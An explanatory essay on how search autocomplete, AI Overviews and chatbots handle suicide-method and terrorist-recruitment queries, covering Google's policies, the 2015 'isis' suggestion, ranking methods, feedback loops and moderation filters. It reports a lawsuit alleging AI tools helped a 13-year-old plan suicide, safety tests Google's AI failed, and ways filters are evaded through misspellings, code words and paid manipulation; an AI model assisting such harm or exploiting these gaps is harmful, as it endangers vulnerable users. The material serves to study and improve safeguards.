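# Why search autocomplete and query answering raise moral questions about suicide methods and other harmful requests

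## What search boxes and chatbots can do with a dangerous query

People ask search engines and chatbots how to die by suicide and how to join a terrorist group. The companies that run these systems have to decide in advance how they will respond, because no employee reads a question before the reply appears. Their choices raise an old ethical question about when someone may withhold information from a person who asks for it, to protect that person or others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Search Engines and Ethics* treats this as a problem about gatekeepers, and discusses whether companies have special moral obligations because they control access to so much of what people read.

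People in distress in the UK and Ireland can call the charity Samaritans on 116 123 at any hour. In the United States, they can call or text 988.

The encyclopedia describes a web search as a person entering some words and the engine returning a list of relevant pages. Present-day systems can do more when the question is dangerous. They may suggest a completion before the person has finished typing, list pages, write an answer, add a crisis panel (a box with a helpline and support links), or withhold something they would otherwise show. Most replies combine several of these.

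### From the first keystroke to the answer

A person in distress opens Google and starts to type a question about how to end their life. The words a person submits to a search engine or chatbot are the *query*. This one is a *method-seeking query*, meaning it asks for practical information on how to carry out suicide or self-harm.

After someone types a few letters, Google's autocomplete software matches the part of the query typed so far, the *prefix*, against the *query log*, the stored record of past searches. It then lists completed queries under the search box. Each one is a *suggestion*, which Google calls a "prediction". According to Google's help page on autocomplete, which suggestions appear also depends on the searcher's language, location and past searches, and on what is trending.

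Search suggestions normally appear as soon as someone starts typing, but dangerous ones should not appear, since Google bars suggestions that are dangerous in themselves or that lead to dangerous content. Automated filters remove most of them, and staff remove those that get through, along with close variants. The person may not notice that anything is missing. Google stresses in a blog post that its autocomplete rules apply only to suggestions, and that anyone can still finish typing the query and see the results.

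Google applies much more permissive rules to the list of web results than to autocomplete suggestions. Its content policies list a few reasons for removing a web result, including child sexual abuse material, certain kinds of personal information, spam and valid legal requests, but not information about suicide methods. Google also prohibits content that could "directly facilitate serious and immediate harm", explicitly including self-harm, but only in what it calls search features, such as suggestions, information panels and results that a device reads aloud.

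Google's *Maximize access to information* gives two reasons for treating search features differently from ordinary listings. People may think a search feature is more credible, and a suggestion can shock someone who never asked for it. Google otherwise favours open access, but it concedes that objectionable pages are more likely to appear when a query closely matches their wording, as a precisely worded query about suicide methods is likely to do. Google commonly places a crisis panel above the results.

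The remaining possibility is a *generated answer*, text that a language model writes in reply to a query, either in a chatbot or above the search results. Google Search offers these answers in two ways. AI Overviews, which had more than 1.5 billion users by May 2025, puts a summary at the top of the results page. AI Mode is a separate tab where people can ask follow-up questions. *AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search* (2025) describes Google's efforts to keep AI Overviews from appearing on "highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics". AI Mode relies on older Search systems to detect signs of self-harm in a query, and is meant to show links in such cases where appropriate. If all of this works as Google intends, a person in distress gets a crisis panel and a list of pages, but no suggestion or written answer.

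The safeguards do not always work. In July 2026 Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates technology for families, tested both products on accounts with Google's safe-search settings for children of 11 and 15. Its report, *Google Search*, covers 2,624 interactions, 652 of them about mental health. Both products received the lowest possible rating and failed on all five severe harms that the testers had marked as red lines, according to Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026). Google replied that the testers had used "a narrow set of ambiguous and contrived queries". The objection has some merit, because the test did not measure how often children meet harmful answers, as eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists* points out. But the test is good evidence that the safeguards can fail on a child's account.

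A standalone chatbot has no list of pages to fall back on, so it must either answer the query or decline to, which is called a *refusal*. It can attach a crisis panel in either case. Google's *An update on our mental health work*, from April 2026, describes a "one-touch" connection to a crisis hotline that the Gemini chatbot displays when a conversation suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. A conversation also gives a system more context than a single search does. AI Mode, like a chatbot, carries earlier questions forward, whereas AI Overviews produces a fresh response to each search.

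Search engines and chatbots are therefore getting hard to tell apart. In early November 2026 the parents of a 13-year-old girl in North Carolina sued Google for negligence, alleging that she had planned her suicide with the help of AI on a school laptop. Her parents intervened in time. The New Indian Express' *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026) reports that her school had blocked Gemini and ChatGPT but not Google Search, which by then contained similar tools. Google answered that AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm and that it was reviewing the claims, which no court has yet tested.

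### The Home Office appeal of 2005

British politicians were arguing about search results for suicide long before any of these products existed. In April 2004 an MP asked the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, whether it would ban websites that promote suicide. In a written answer recorded in Hansard (2004), the official record of Parliament, the minister Paul Goggins said that aiding or encouraging another person's suicide was a crime, but the courts had held that simply providing information about suicide was not necessarily one.

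That left ministers with little legal power over informational pages, so the Home Office tried persuasion. On 11 October 2005 the Guardian reported that the department was appealing to search companies to change the order of their results. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Should Search Engines Censor Suicide Searches and How-To's?* (2005), the aim was for people who searched for "suicide" to see the Samaritans' site long before any page about methods. Search Engine Roundtable, quoting the Guardian a day later, listed Yahoo and AOL among the companies in the talks. A Home Office spokesperson told Community Care, a magazine for social workers, that the government preferred this approach to legislation because a law against harmful suicide sites might also outlaw sites that offered advice and support to people in distress.

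Sceptics checked the search results themselves. In *Does the government know how search engines work?*, the MP Lynne Featherstone (2005) reported that a search on the day of the Guardian's story put support groups first and the Samaritans in the top ten. Featherstone argued that public bodies that wanted the charity to rank higher could link to it more. Search Engine Watch's *UK Government Pondering Changes To Searches On Suicides* compared four engines and found that only Ask listed any pages of practical advice. It listed two, although one result on MSN led to a discussion group that did not try to prevent suicide.

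Both checks used a broad term, so we can learn little from them about what someone looking for instructions would have found. University of Bristol researchers later examined that case with an *audit*, a study that sends chosen queries to a live system and codes the results. They entered 12 search terms into four engines and analysed the first ten results from each search, which gave them 480 hits on 240 different sites.

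The companies partly complied. By about 2006 AOL, Google and Microsoft were giving priority to suicide charities for certain words and phrases, according to The Independent's *Teens die after logging into 'suicide chat rooms'*. Autocomplete then created a problem the Home Office had not raised. In September 2009 Search Engine Roundtable described a complaint from a man who received a suggestion about suicide when he began typing an unrelated question. On 11 November 2010, five years after the appeal, Google began showing the Samaritans' number above its UK results for a range of suicide-related searches (Samaritans, 2010).

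These measures did not always work together. Around 2015 a Vice reporter tried suicide-related queries on Google, Bing and Yahoo. Google left out method-related suggestions as the reporter typed, but displayed some once the results page had loaded. Choosing one of them made the helpline box disappear. These observations are too old to describe any current product, but they show why it matters to judge each response separately, since a company can withhold information at one stage and then supply it at the next.

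### The argument for withholding

The case that the Home Office was making, and that regulators and bereaved families still make, rests on four premises:

1. Some of the people who type the query are at risk of acting.
2. What the system shows them makes the act likelier or deadlier.
3. The company is responsible for that contribution.
4. The harm prevented outweighs the cost to everyone else who has reason to ask.

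If all four hold, the company should withhold what it would otherwise have shown.

Premise 1 is only that some searchers are in danger, which few would deny. *Protecting people from online suicide and self harm material* (2025), an explainer from the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, links a number of deaths in the country to online material that gave detailed information on methods or encouraged suicidal behaviour. Ofcom adds that some people look for this material, while others come across it by accident or through a recommendation. How many searchers are in danger, and whether a system can tell them apart from the rest, is much less certain, and the answer affects how much the argument depends on the other premises.

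Premise 2 is a causal claim, and linking a death to a web page does not prove it, because the person might have acted the same way without reading about the method. A Search Engine Roundtable writer made a similar argument in 2005, saying that young people would look up and discuss the subject "one way or another" whatever search engines did. A weaker version of the premise could still be true. Even if withholding information prevents no attempts, it may still save lives if fewer attempts are fatal.

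Companies have contested premise 3 by arguing that their systems only reflect what other people have typed or published. Google says that its predictions are not assertions of fact or opinion. *Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions* (2020) recounts a case in which a court rejected a similar defence. Autocomplete had paired a name with the French word for a scam, and Google argued that users' searches had produced the pairing. The court held Google responsible anyway. The ruling applies only partly to suicide, because it concerned harm to a bystander's reputation, whereas here the person harmed is the one typing the query. Samaritans holds that search companies have a social responsibility to promote credible sources of support and could do more to reduce unhelpful completions.

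The interests that weigh against premise 4 include those of nurses, novelists, researchers, relatives trying to understand a death, and people who have suicidal thoughts and want to read about them without acting. In 2005, a Search Engine Watch writer raised a harder case, observing that nobody wants a depressed teenager to find instructions easily, but that views may change when the searcher has a painful terminal illness.

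The argument can justify one response but not another. Withholding a suggestion easily satisfies premise 4, because a determined searcher only has to type for a few more seconds, and people who were asking about something else are spared the suggestion. Removing a page from the list burdens searchers far more, because it puts the page out of reach for everyone who relies on that search engine. When the company's own model composes an answer, it is harder to argue that the company merely passed on someone else's words. The case for a crisis panel hardly depends on the argument. If some searchers are at risk and the panel barely inconveniences the others, there is a case for showing it even if information about methods never changed what anyone did.

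### Where terrorism differs

Google's rules on terrorism are much like its rules on self-harm. Google bars from its search features anything produced by organisations that use violence against civilians for political, religious or ideological ends, and anything that helps such groups recruit. It removes this material from the list of web results only if the law or another policy requires it.

The four premises can be restated for someone who searches for a way to join such a group, but the balance between them shifts. When an adult asks about suicide, withholding information is meant to protect the person asking, who can object that the decision is theirs. A would-be recruit cannot make that objection, because the main victims of an attack are third parties who did not consent. Objections to protecting people from themselves therefore lose most of their force, though they keep a little because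 recruits may die too, and some are children whom adults have groomed.

Other objections are as strong as before. Journalists, scholars and worried parents search for recruitment material to understand it, and Google's policy exempts educational and documentary content that gives enough context. The path to harm is also longer, since a reader must be persuaded, make contact and be accepted before anyone else is in danger. Recruitment material also raises a political problem that has no close parallel in the case of suicide. Google's definition includes groups that governments have designated as terrorist, so whom a government lists can affect what a search engine will suggest or say.

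## How autocomplete chooses its suggestions

Google's software first produces a list of candidate suggestions, mainly by counting what people have searched for before, and Google then removes those that break its rules. Counting past searches works well for ordinary searches, but in 2015 it also led Google to suggest "isis" to people who had typed "how can I join".

### Counting past searches

Researchers call the basic method *most popular completion*. Mishra, Mandal and colleagues (2025), in *Chat-Ghosting*, credit it to a 2011 paper by Ziv Bar-Yossef and Naama Kraus. The software collects every query in the log that begins with the prefix, then ranks them by how often people submitted each one. For a prefix p and a logged query q that begins with it, the score is

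P(q | p) = f(q) / Σ f(q′)

where f(q) is the number of times q appears in the log, and the sum runs over all the logged queries q′ that begin with p. In other words, the score is the share of past searches beginning with p that turned out to be q. *Neural Methods for Effective, Efficient, and Exposure-Aware Information Retrieval* (2020) describes this as a maximum-likelihood estimate, which means that no other set of probabilities would make the searches in the log more likely.

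Suppose that a log contains five queries beginning with "how can I join", with these fictitious counts:

| Logged query | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| how can I join the police | 4,000 | 40% |
| how can I join a union | 2,500 | 25% |
| how can I join the illuminati | 2,000 | 20% |
| how can I join isis | 1,000 | 10% |
| how can I join interpol | 500 | 5% |

A search box with room for four suggestions would show the first four, including "isis", although nine out of ten people who typed those words wanted something else. Dividing by the total does not affect the order, because the total is the same for every candidate. The shares change as the person keeps typing. If the next letter is an "i", only "isis" and "interpol" still match, so the total falls to 1,500 and the share for "isis" rises from 10% to 67%, although the number of searches for it has not changed.

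Suggestions have to appear between keystrokes, so companies store the query log in a form that is fast to search. One common choice is a *trie*, a tree in which each branch adds one character. Following the letters of the prefix leads to every query that begins with them. eBay's system can serve about 135,000 queries a second on a single 80-core machine at half capacity (*Efficient and Effective Query Auto-Completion*, 2020), which is too fast for anyone to review suggestions as they appear.

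### Adjusting the count

Google starts from common queries and then adjusts for several other factors, including recency. More people usually search for a basketball team than for any one of its games, but after a big win over a rival, Google may suggest the game. The same adjustment could briefly raise a query about a dangerous subject after a news story leads many people to look it up.

Suggestions also depend on the user's location and language. People in California and Ontario who type "driving test" get suggestions that name different locations, and the Canadians see "centre" where the Americans see "center".

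Google also uses a person's past searches to choose suggestions. *Personalized Language Model for Query Auto-Completion* (Jaech and Ostendorf, 2018) describes a system whose top five completions for "ba" included "baby names" and a shop selling baby goods when it had no information about the user. After the user made five searches about sport, both dropped out, and "basketball" and "baseball" moved into second and third place. *Session-Aware Query Auto-completion using Extreme Multi-label Ranking* (2020) found, using old AOL search logs, that earlier searches help most when someone has typed only a few characters. A person who has spent the evening searching about despair might therefore see more completions on that subject after typing a few letters, unless a filter removes them.

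The last adjustment deals with long or unusual queries. Few people have typed "the name of the thing at the front of a ship", but many have typed "the front of a ship", so Google can predict the end of the query without having seen the whole. *Efficient Neural Query Auto Completion* (2020) describes a simple method in which the software finds the most common endings that start with the last word typed, which may be incomplete, and puts the earlier words back in front. Google also uses word patterns from across the web. As a result, some suggestions may be queries that nobody has submitted in full.

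All this makes the suggestions hard to interpret from outside. Google warns that they are not simply the most common searches on a topic. During the 2016 American election, people noticed that Google completed "lying" with Donald Trump's nickname for Ted Cruz, but did not complete "crooked" with his nickname for Hillary Clinton. Google told Search Engine Land, in *Google says it's not deliberately filtering "Crooked Hillary" suggested search*, that it had done nothing deliberate to favour Clinton, a claim users could not have checked from the search box alone.

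### Completions that no log contains

Joining common endings to a prefix works only if the ending is common. A *language model*, a program trained on text to estimate what comes next, can score any completion, including one that appears in no log. It works through the completion one piece at a time, where a piece may be a character, part of a word or a whole word. If the pieces are c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ, the score is

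P(c₁…cₙ | p) = P(c₁ | p) × P(c₂ | p, c₁) × … × P(cₙ | p, c₁…cₙ₋₁)

Suppose someone types "how can I join a local" and no logged query begins that way. A system that only counts past queries would have nothing to suggest. A language model might estimate a 2% chance that the next word is "beekeeping", a 50% chance that "club" follows, and a 60% chance that the query then ends. Multiplying these gives "how can I join a local beekeeping club" a probability of 0.6%, which is enough if the other completions score lower. Scoring every possible completion would take far too long, so the software extends the most promising ones a step at a time and drops the rest. Jaech and Ostendorf's system kept 100 at each step.

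They trained it on about 12 million AOL queries from 2006 and tested it on a million more from other people. Their measure, *mean reciprocal rank*, averages points for each list of suggestions: 1 point if the query the person submitted comes first, half a point if second, a third if third, and so on, with nothing if it is missing from the top ten. Counting scored 0.292 on prefixes that had appeared in the training data and zero on those that had not. Their best model scored 0.335 and 0.298.

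Mishra and colleagues compared methods for completing what people type to a chatbot, where the software usually shows one continuation inside the text box instead of a list. Counting methods were faster and more accurate on messages that matched earlier ones, but language models did better on new ones. Most messages in conversation are new. In one collection of everyday dialogue they tested, 94% of the test messages were new.

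Models that write suggestions can also write bad ones. In *Unifying Ranking and Generation in Query Auto-Completion*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe an Apple system they tested in a live search service for mobile apps. The system gives a language model logged queries that match what the person has typed, along with descriptions of relevant apps, and the model writes the whole list of suggestions at once. In one example, a person types "i feel deep depression" and gets suggestions about mental health support and crisis hotlines.

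The researchers tested the new system and an older one, which drew its candidates from the query log, on 50,000 prefixes that people had typed. The older system offered at least one suggestion for 84.6% of the prefixes, and the new one for 93.0%. But the share of prefixes that led to an unsafe suggestion also rose, from 0.37% to 0.65%. Wider coverage explains only part of this rise, because among prefixes that received any suggestions, the rate still rose from about 0.44% to 0.70%. An automatic classifier judged which suggestions were unsafe, and the researchers had used the same classifier to train the new model. The model may therefore have learned to avoid only the unsafe suggestions that the classifier detects, in which case the real difference is larger.

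Apple also had to choose how much safety should count in training. Each list of suggestions received a weighted sum of six scores, including one for safety and one for engagement, meaning the likelihood that people would click on a suggestion or download an app. A list in the wrong format scored zero overall. An unsafe list lost only its safety points, so its other scores could partly make up for the loss. The researchers also used the classifier to filter their data, and training on the combined score cut the unsafe rate from 1.01% to 0.65%. Including engagement in the score hardly changed that rate. The weights were a matter of judgement, and the researchers say they tuned them to business needs as well as users' experience.

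Companies have good commercial reasons to adopt such systems. When Apple sent a tenth of its live traffic to the new one, people typed 5.44% fewer characters and accepted 3.46% more suggestions. Google is moving the same way. In *A new era for AI Search*, from May 2026, it announced a redesigned search box with "AI-powered suggestions that go beyond autocomplete". The defence that autocomplete only reflects what other people have typed fits a suggestion taken straight from the log much better than one that a model has composed.

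### How suggestions reinforce themselves

Suggestions also affect the data that later suggestions come from. When someone picks a suggestion, the search engine logs it as a search. This raises the suggestion's search count, which helps keep it near the top, where more people will pick it.

The strength of this effect depends on how much people favour the top of the list. In *On User Interactions with Query Auto-Completion* (2014), Mitra, Shokouhi and colleagues analysed about 1.6 million queries submitted to Bing in one week of February 2014. People used the second suggestion less than 40% as often as the first. The researchers could not tell whether this was because the first suggestion was usually better or because people tend to choose whatever comes first. An experiment by Hofmann and colleagues, described in *Examining Autocompletion as a Basic Concept for Interaction with Generative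 AI* (2022), indicates that position matters in itself, since participants concentrated on the top of the list even when the suggestions were shuffled.

For example, two completions of the same prefix might have logged counts of 1,000 and 900, with people equally interested in both from then on. Of the 1,000 people who type the prefix each week, 100 take the first suggestion because it is first, 40 take the second, and 860 type out their full query, splitting evenly between the two. After ten weeks the counts are 6,300 and 5,600, so the gap has grown from 100 to 700. Without autocomplete it would still be 100. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey of research on recommendation software, describes simulations with the same pattern, in which popular items become more popular and the rest less so.

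Djoerd Hiemstra, a computer scientist at Radboud University, calls this a "destructive feedback loop" in *Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions*. He notes that people may select an offensive suggestion because it confuses or stuns them, and the software then treats the selection as a sign of demand. Some of the Bing results suggest that questions like "how can I join" are especially exposed to this. People used autocomplete more than average for how-to queries. They also tended to use it at the end of a word, with about 38% of uses coming right after the last letter and almost 15% after the space that followed. However, the study counted only suggestions that people submitted, so it could not measure how suggestions affected people who read them but did not submit them.

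One case gives some evidence of how many searches a suggestion creates. In 2016 Google removed an antisemitic question from its suggestions. According to Hiemstra, Seth Stephens-Davidowitz found that people asked such questions about 10% less often in the following 12 months than in the 12 months before. Something else may have caused part of the fall, but if the figure is roughly right, about nine in ten of these searches would have happened without the suggestion.

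Engineers can weaken the loop by changing the examples the system learns from. Rajan, Verma and Liu (2025) describe doing this at Walmart in *Synthetic Prefixes to Mitigate Bias in Real-Time Neural Query Autocomplete*. They took queries that people had typed without using autocomplete and cut each one off at a point where shoppers typically pick a suggestion. The full query became the right answer for that prefix, so "black leather jacket" could be the right answer for "black l" even if autocomplete had never offered it. They mixed these examples with records of real clicks, because people who ignore suggestions may not search like people who use them. In a live test, the new ranking system placed the query that shoppers chose slightly higher in the list, improving mean reciprocal rank by just over 1%. The comparison does not show how much of that improvement came from weakening the loop,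 since the new system also replaced a simpler model.

### The "isis" suggestion of 2015

By February 2015 the jihadist group ISIS had conquered a large area of Iraq and Syria and was recruiting abroad, partly through social media. The BBC found that when people in the UK typed "how can I join" into Google, "isis" was the fourth suggestion, after "the police", "the illuminati" and "a union". In the United States it was second, between "the illuminati" and "kkk", according to a Search Engine Land report cited in Digital Journal's *Google search autosuggests ISIS for ‘How Can I Join…’*. Bing also suggested ISIS, but only after the person typed "i".

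Google removed the suggestion "how can I join ISIS" after the BBC told the company about it (Holden, 2015, *Google Removes ‘How Can I Join ISIS’ Autosuggestion*). Google's spokesperson did not say how the suggestion had got there, but said that the company updated its systems from time to time and excluded only a few kinds of query, such as those about hate speech, violence, pornography or copyright infringement. Terrorism was not among these examples, though it now has its own entry in Google's autocomplete policies.

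Danny Sullivan, the founding editor of Search Engine Land, said the suggestion appeared because many people were typing the question, though they might have wanted to learn about ISIS rather than join it. Sullivan was judging from outside Google, and the company's other adjustments may have played a part. For example, constant news coverage of ISIS could have raised the query's rank.

The other suggestions on the list support his reading. "The illuminati" came first in the United States and second in the UK. The Illuminati are a secret society best known from conspiracy theories, and it is hard to believe that so many people seriously wanted to join. Most were probably curious or joking. The searches for "isis" could have come from students, journalists, worried parents and people testing Google's suggestions, along with some who did want to join.

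A query count records how often people typed a query, but not why. Even a large count is poor evidence that many people want to do what the query describes. A plain count also doesn't distinguish fifty people who searched once from one person who searched fifty times. When the query is about suicide, a search by someone in danger adds as much to the total as a search by a nurse. Other signals might help tell these searches apart, but that would require inferring motive.

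However, the suggestion reaches everyone who types the prefix, whatever earlier searchers' reasons were. Someone curious about ISIS could have helped put the question in front of a lonely teenager a month later. Even if we know that most earlier searchers were harmless, we know little about how the suggestion will affect the people who see it next.

### Searches submitted in bulk

Some logged queries do not express anyone's interest. A plain count includes every search, genuine or not, so anyone who can get enough people or programs to submit the same query can make it look popular.

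Wang, Mi and colleagues (2018), in *Game of missuggestions*, measured how common manipulated suggestions were. They collected 114 million pairs of prefixes and suggestions, and looked for suggestions that were unusually far in meaning from the prefix and had search results unlike those for the prefix. They found more than 383,000 manipulated suggestions across Google, Bing and Yahoo. When they checked a sample of 1,000 by hand, about 95% of the detections were correct. They also paid a manipulation service to promote a phrase of their own, and within a month it was Google's first suggestion.

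At least 0.48% of the Google suggestions in the study were manipulated. This figure can't be generalized to all Google suggestions, because the researchers deliberately started from many gambling and pharmaceutical terms, which attract manipulation. Most of the manipulation was commercial, and 5.6% of the manipulated suggestions led to results that included a compromised or malicious website. The study offers no evidence that anyone has promoted queries about suicide or terrorism this way, but the method does not depend on the subject, so a company cannot assume that a dangerous suggestion reflects real demand.

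### Suggestions without a query log

Hiemstra proposed a more radical remedy in 2020, replacing query logs entirely with *anchor text*, the clickable words of a link on a web page. These words are usually a short description of another page, so they look much like a query. The software counts how often each piece of link text occurs on the web and suggests the most common pieces that begin with the prefix. Picking a suggestion does not create a link, so the feedback loop largely disappears.

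To test the idea, Hiemstra used AOL queries from 2006. One system drew on 3.3 million different queries from the log. The other drew on 46 million pieces of link text from about half a billion English web pages, keeping only text that occurred at least 15 times. Both then tried to predict 952 later queries from their opening characters or words. The scores are mean reciprocal ranks, so higher is better:

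| Typed so far | Query log | Link text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 character | 0.026 | 0.006 |
| 3 characters | 0.135 | 0.066 |
| 5 characters | 0.227 | 0.180 |
| 1 word | 0.271 | 0.251 |
| 2 words | 0.354 | 0.415 |
| 5 words | 0.366 | 0.443 |

The query log did better at first, and link text needed about one more character to reach the same score. From the second word onwards, link text was ahead. That is a surprisingly good result for such a simple method, but link text had advantages in this comparison. The log covered only about two months, far less data than a large search engine has. The web pages dated from 2009, three years after the queries, so the link text may have included phrases that had only recently become common when people typed them.

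Hiemstra proposed using link text to reduce harmful suggestions but did not measure whether it does. It might, because people type things into a search box in private that they would be unlikely to publish as a link. But newspapers put alarming phrases in headlines, and other sites link to those headlines, so enough coverage of the question "how can I join isis" could make it common link text too. Hiemstra acknowledges that people can also manipulate links, and that link text may reflect new events more slowly than a query log does.

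## Which suggestions are withheld, and how they are found

Some candidate suggestions will be unfit to show, whether a search engine takes them from a query log, from link text or from a language model. The company has to decide what counts as unfit, then find those suggestions among the billions it offers each day. *On the Social and Technical Challenges of Web Search Autosuggestion Moderation* (Hazen, Olteanu and colleagues, 2020) describes both tasks from the inside, since all five authors worked at Microsoft, which owns Bing.

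### Four kinds of problematic suggestion

There is no standard definition of a bad suggestion. Hazen and colleagues call a suggestion *problematic* if it may be unexpectedly offensive, discriminatory or biased, or if it may promote deceit, misinformation or other harmful content, which for them includes suicidal content. This covers suggestions that do harm in quite different ways:

| Kind | Example | Whom it may harm | What a reviewer needs to know |
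|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | "women are evil" | People in the group | How they would read the words |
| Defamatory | a person's name, then "running a scam" | That person | Whether the claim is true |
| Misleading | "climate change is not proven" | Anyone who believes it | What the evidence shows |
| Dangerous to the searcher | a question about ways to hurt oneself | The person typing | What that person might do next |

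The kinds overlap. For example, a suggestion that a mental illness is fake insults people who have it, misleads everyone else, and could lead a patient to stop treatment. Suggestions about joining a terrorist group don't fit the table well, because the danger is mainly to third parties. Hazen and colleagues class them as illicit, along with death threats and people's home addresses. They put suicidal and self-harm content under "other problematic categories", with cruelty to animals and reminders of traumatic events.

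Earlier research concentrated on pornography and on abuse of people and groups. Filters built to catch these may do poorly with suicide, because a query seeking a method can be polite, grammatical and free of accusations. Stereotypes are hard to detect for a similar reason. "Girls should play softball" contains no objectionable word, but it can reinforce the idea that baseball is for boys. In *Examining racial stereotypes in YouTube autocomplete suggestions*, Ha, Kong and Jhaver (2025) had to read YouTube's suggestions about four racial groups closely to identify stereotypes about matters such as appearance, ability and culture.

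### When the prefix makes the difference

Whether a suggestion is harmful can depend on the prefix it follows. In *When Are Search Completion Suggestions Problematic?*, Olteanu, Diaz and Kazai (2020) studied this in a series of experiments with crowd workers, using queries from search logs. They varied the prefix, what the imagined searcher might have been looking for, and which suggestions appeared. This let them separate suggestions that people found problematic in themselves from those found problematic only after a particular prefix. They did this for both common searches and *search voids*, topics that few or no people search for.

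Enough suggestions fell into the second group for the researchers to warn that companies can miss them when labeling data, because someone who sees only the completed query cannot tell that it would be a shock after certain prefixes. Hazen and colleagues give the example of a question about why teenagers end their lives. A parent who has typed most of that question is unlikely to object when Google or Bing finishes it, but one who has typed only "why do teens", intending to ask about sleep, might well object.

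A query of 30 characters can appear as a suggestion after any of 29 shorter prefixes, so labelling every combination of prefix and suggestion for a thousand such queries would require 29,000 judgments. A company could avoid most of this work by offering a sensitive completion only to people who have already typed the sensitive word. This would work well to avoid shocking people with unexpected suggestions, but badly for queries seeking suicide methods, because someone who has already typed the word is more likely to be in danger than someone who has not.

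Labellers also disagree. In the United States a "black and tan" is a drink made by layering two beers, but in Ireland the name recalls a British force notorious for brutality during the struggle for independence. If four American labellers and one Irish labeller voted on a suggestion containing the phrase, it would probably pass. Hazen and colleagues doubt that a majority vote is the right test, because a small minority may have good reason to find a suggestion highly problematic. For suggestions about suicide, that minority may include the people the filter is meant to protect.

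### From discovery to removal

Moderation begins with people and software finding and labeling examples of problematic queries. Engineers then use these examples to build filters.

The simplest way to find harmful suggestions is to let users report them. Companies usually remove a reported suggestion quickly, and UK rules now require them to act on some of these reports. But someone has to see the suggestion first, and users mostly report the obvious cases. Reporting is especially weak for suicide, because a person who is looking for a method and is offered one has no reason to complain. Companies therefore also use *red teams*, independent workers who test the search box for harmful suggestions before the public sees them.

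Reviewers can use one problematic query to find others. If a reviewer finds an insult after "why is" and a politician's name, software can collect everything else that people have typed in the same pattern. Software can also find problematic queries that share no words with the example. It represents queries as points, which lie close together if the people who submitted the queries clicked on similar results, and a reviewer can look through the neighbours of a query already known to be bad. This could reveal a code word for self-harm, if people who type it open the same pages as people who type the ordinary term. In *active learning*, reviewers label the queries that a classifier scored closest to its cut-off, and engineers then retrain the classifier on those labels.

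Suggestions can also be judged by the pages they lead to. Hazen and colleagues argue that a search engine should never suggest a query that leads to sites inciting violence or promoting illegal activity, even if the wording is innocent. Google also tries to withhold suggestions that lead to dangerous content. A company may therefore withhold a suggestion because of a page it leads to, while anyone who types the full query can still reach that page.

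Search engines usually combine several filters, starting with *block lists*. A list of forbidden words is fast but crude, since one that includes "scum" to stop an insult would also stop "what is pond scum". A list of whole queries avoids that mistake and lets a moderator remove a reported suggestion at once, but it misses any new wording. A single template can cover every combination of a person's name and a term from a list of insults, though someone has to keep the templates and the list up to date.

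Classifiers can catch wordings that nobody has listed, but they also flag more harmless queries. When dangerous queries are rare, even an accurate classifier will withhold many more harmless suggestions than dangerous ones. Suppose that 1,000 of a million candidates are dangerous, and that a classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would withhold 950 dangerous suggestions and 9,990 harmless ones, and let 50 dangerous ones through. A stricter setting would let fewer dangerous suggestions through but withhold more harmless ones. For autocomplete this is often worthwhile, because someone who loses a harmless suggestion only has to keep typing.

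Removing a suggestion also makes room for the next one. If a moderator blocks "isis" as a completion of "how can I join", the fifth candidate moves up to fourth place. In the invented log used earlier, that candidate was "interpol", but it could have been another armed group that the filters had missed. Some companies guard against this with an *N-strike rule*, which withholds every suggestion for a prefix once the filters have flagged N of its top candidates. If N is two, flagging a second armed group near the top would leave "how can I join" with no suggestions, and people asking about the police or a union would have to type the rest themselves. Hazen and colleagues observed that neither Google nor Bing offered any suggestions after "jews are", "muslims are" or "catholics are", prefixes that had previously produced several highly inappropriate ones.

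### What gets past the filters

These methods work best on common queries, which tend to be short and repetitive, so a modest number of rules can cover many of them. Rare queries are harder because reviewers are unlikely to have seen them, and too few people have clicked on their results for software to reliably group them with similar queries. A rare prefix also has few competing completions, so a handful of searches can push a bad one to the top.

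Rare queries often return worse pages, too. According to Data & Society's *Data Voids* (2018), search engines are more likely to return low-quality or problematic pages when there is little good material on a subject. Searchers seldom look past the first page of results, and on Bing fewer than 3% of queries lead to the second. A suggestion that leads to such a subject can therefore do more harm than its wording indicates.

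Misspellings and slang can get past a filter even when the subject is common. In Bing's logs, Hazen and colleagues found insults respelled so that a reader would understand them but a word list would miss them, such as "eediot". Typing errors can have the same effect. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s Bing keeps surfacing racist, offensive, and probably-illegal images* (2018) relayed the journalist Chris Hoffman's finding that typing "gril" instead of "girl" brought up exploitative suggestions. Microsoft then removed the offensive terms, but as Engadget (2018) pointed out, removing a reported suggestion is much easier than catching it in advance. People in distress also make typing errors, and a filter trained on last year's queries has no examples of a code word that people began using last month.

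Most of this work is harder in another language. Engineers have to rebuild the word lists and templates, and they need labellers who know how its speakers talk about the subject. A company with few staff who speak a language may not learn that its filters are failing until a user complains.

Harmful suggestions are harder to catch when the prefix is harmless. An N-strike rule does little for the prefix "why do teens" because most of its completions are innocent and the filters may flag only one. If labellers have judged that completion acceptable as a query, no filter will stop it.

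Filters also block harmless queries that look harmful. "Prince William trash" is probably a search for rubbish collection in Prince William County, Virginia, and "stupid girl Jennifer Nettles" refers to a song. Software can avoid some of these mistakes by checking queries against a database of places, businesses and titles. Searches about suicide need the same care, since bereavement groups, prevention courses and novels may have the word in their names.

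### What Google and Microsoft promise

Seven of Google's rules for search features apply to autocomplete. They cover dangerous, harassing, hateful, sexually explicit and terrorist content, violence and gore, and vulgar language. Google's examples of dangerous content include dangerous goods, services and activities, and self-harm "such as mutilation, eating disorders, or drug abuse". They don't include suicide, although Vice reported that a 2014 version of Google's autocomplete page mentioned it. The omission probably makes little difference to suggestions about suicide methods, because the rule covers anything that could directly facilitate serious and immediate harm. It is less clear whether the rule covers a suggestion that expresses despair without asking how to do anything.

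The rule on terrorist content covers recruitment material, incitement to violence and the celebration of attacks, so it would presumably bar a suggestion about how to join ISIS. Google has four more rules that apply only to autocomplete. They bar suggestions that take a political side or make claims about election integrity, that contain dangerous health claims, that attach disparaging or sensitive terms to named people, or that accuse someone of a serious malevolent act without good evidence.

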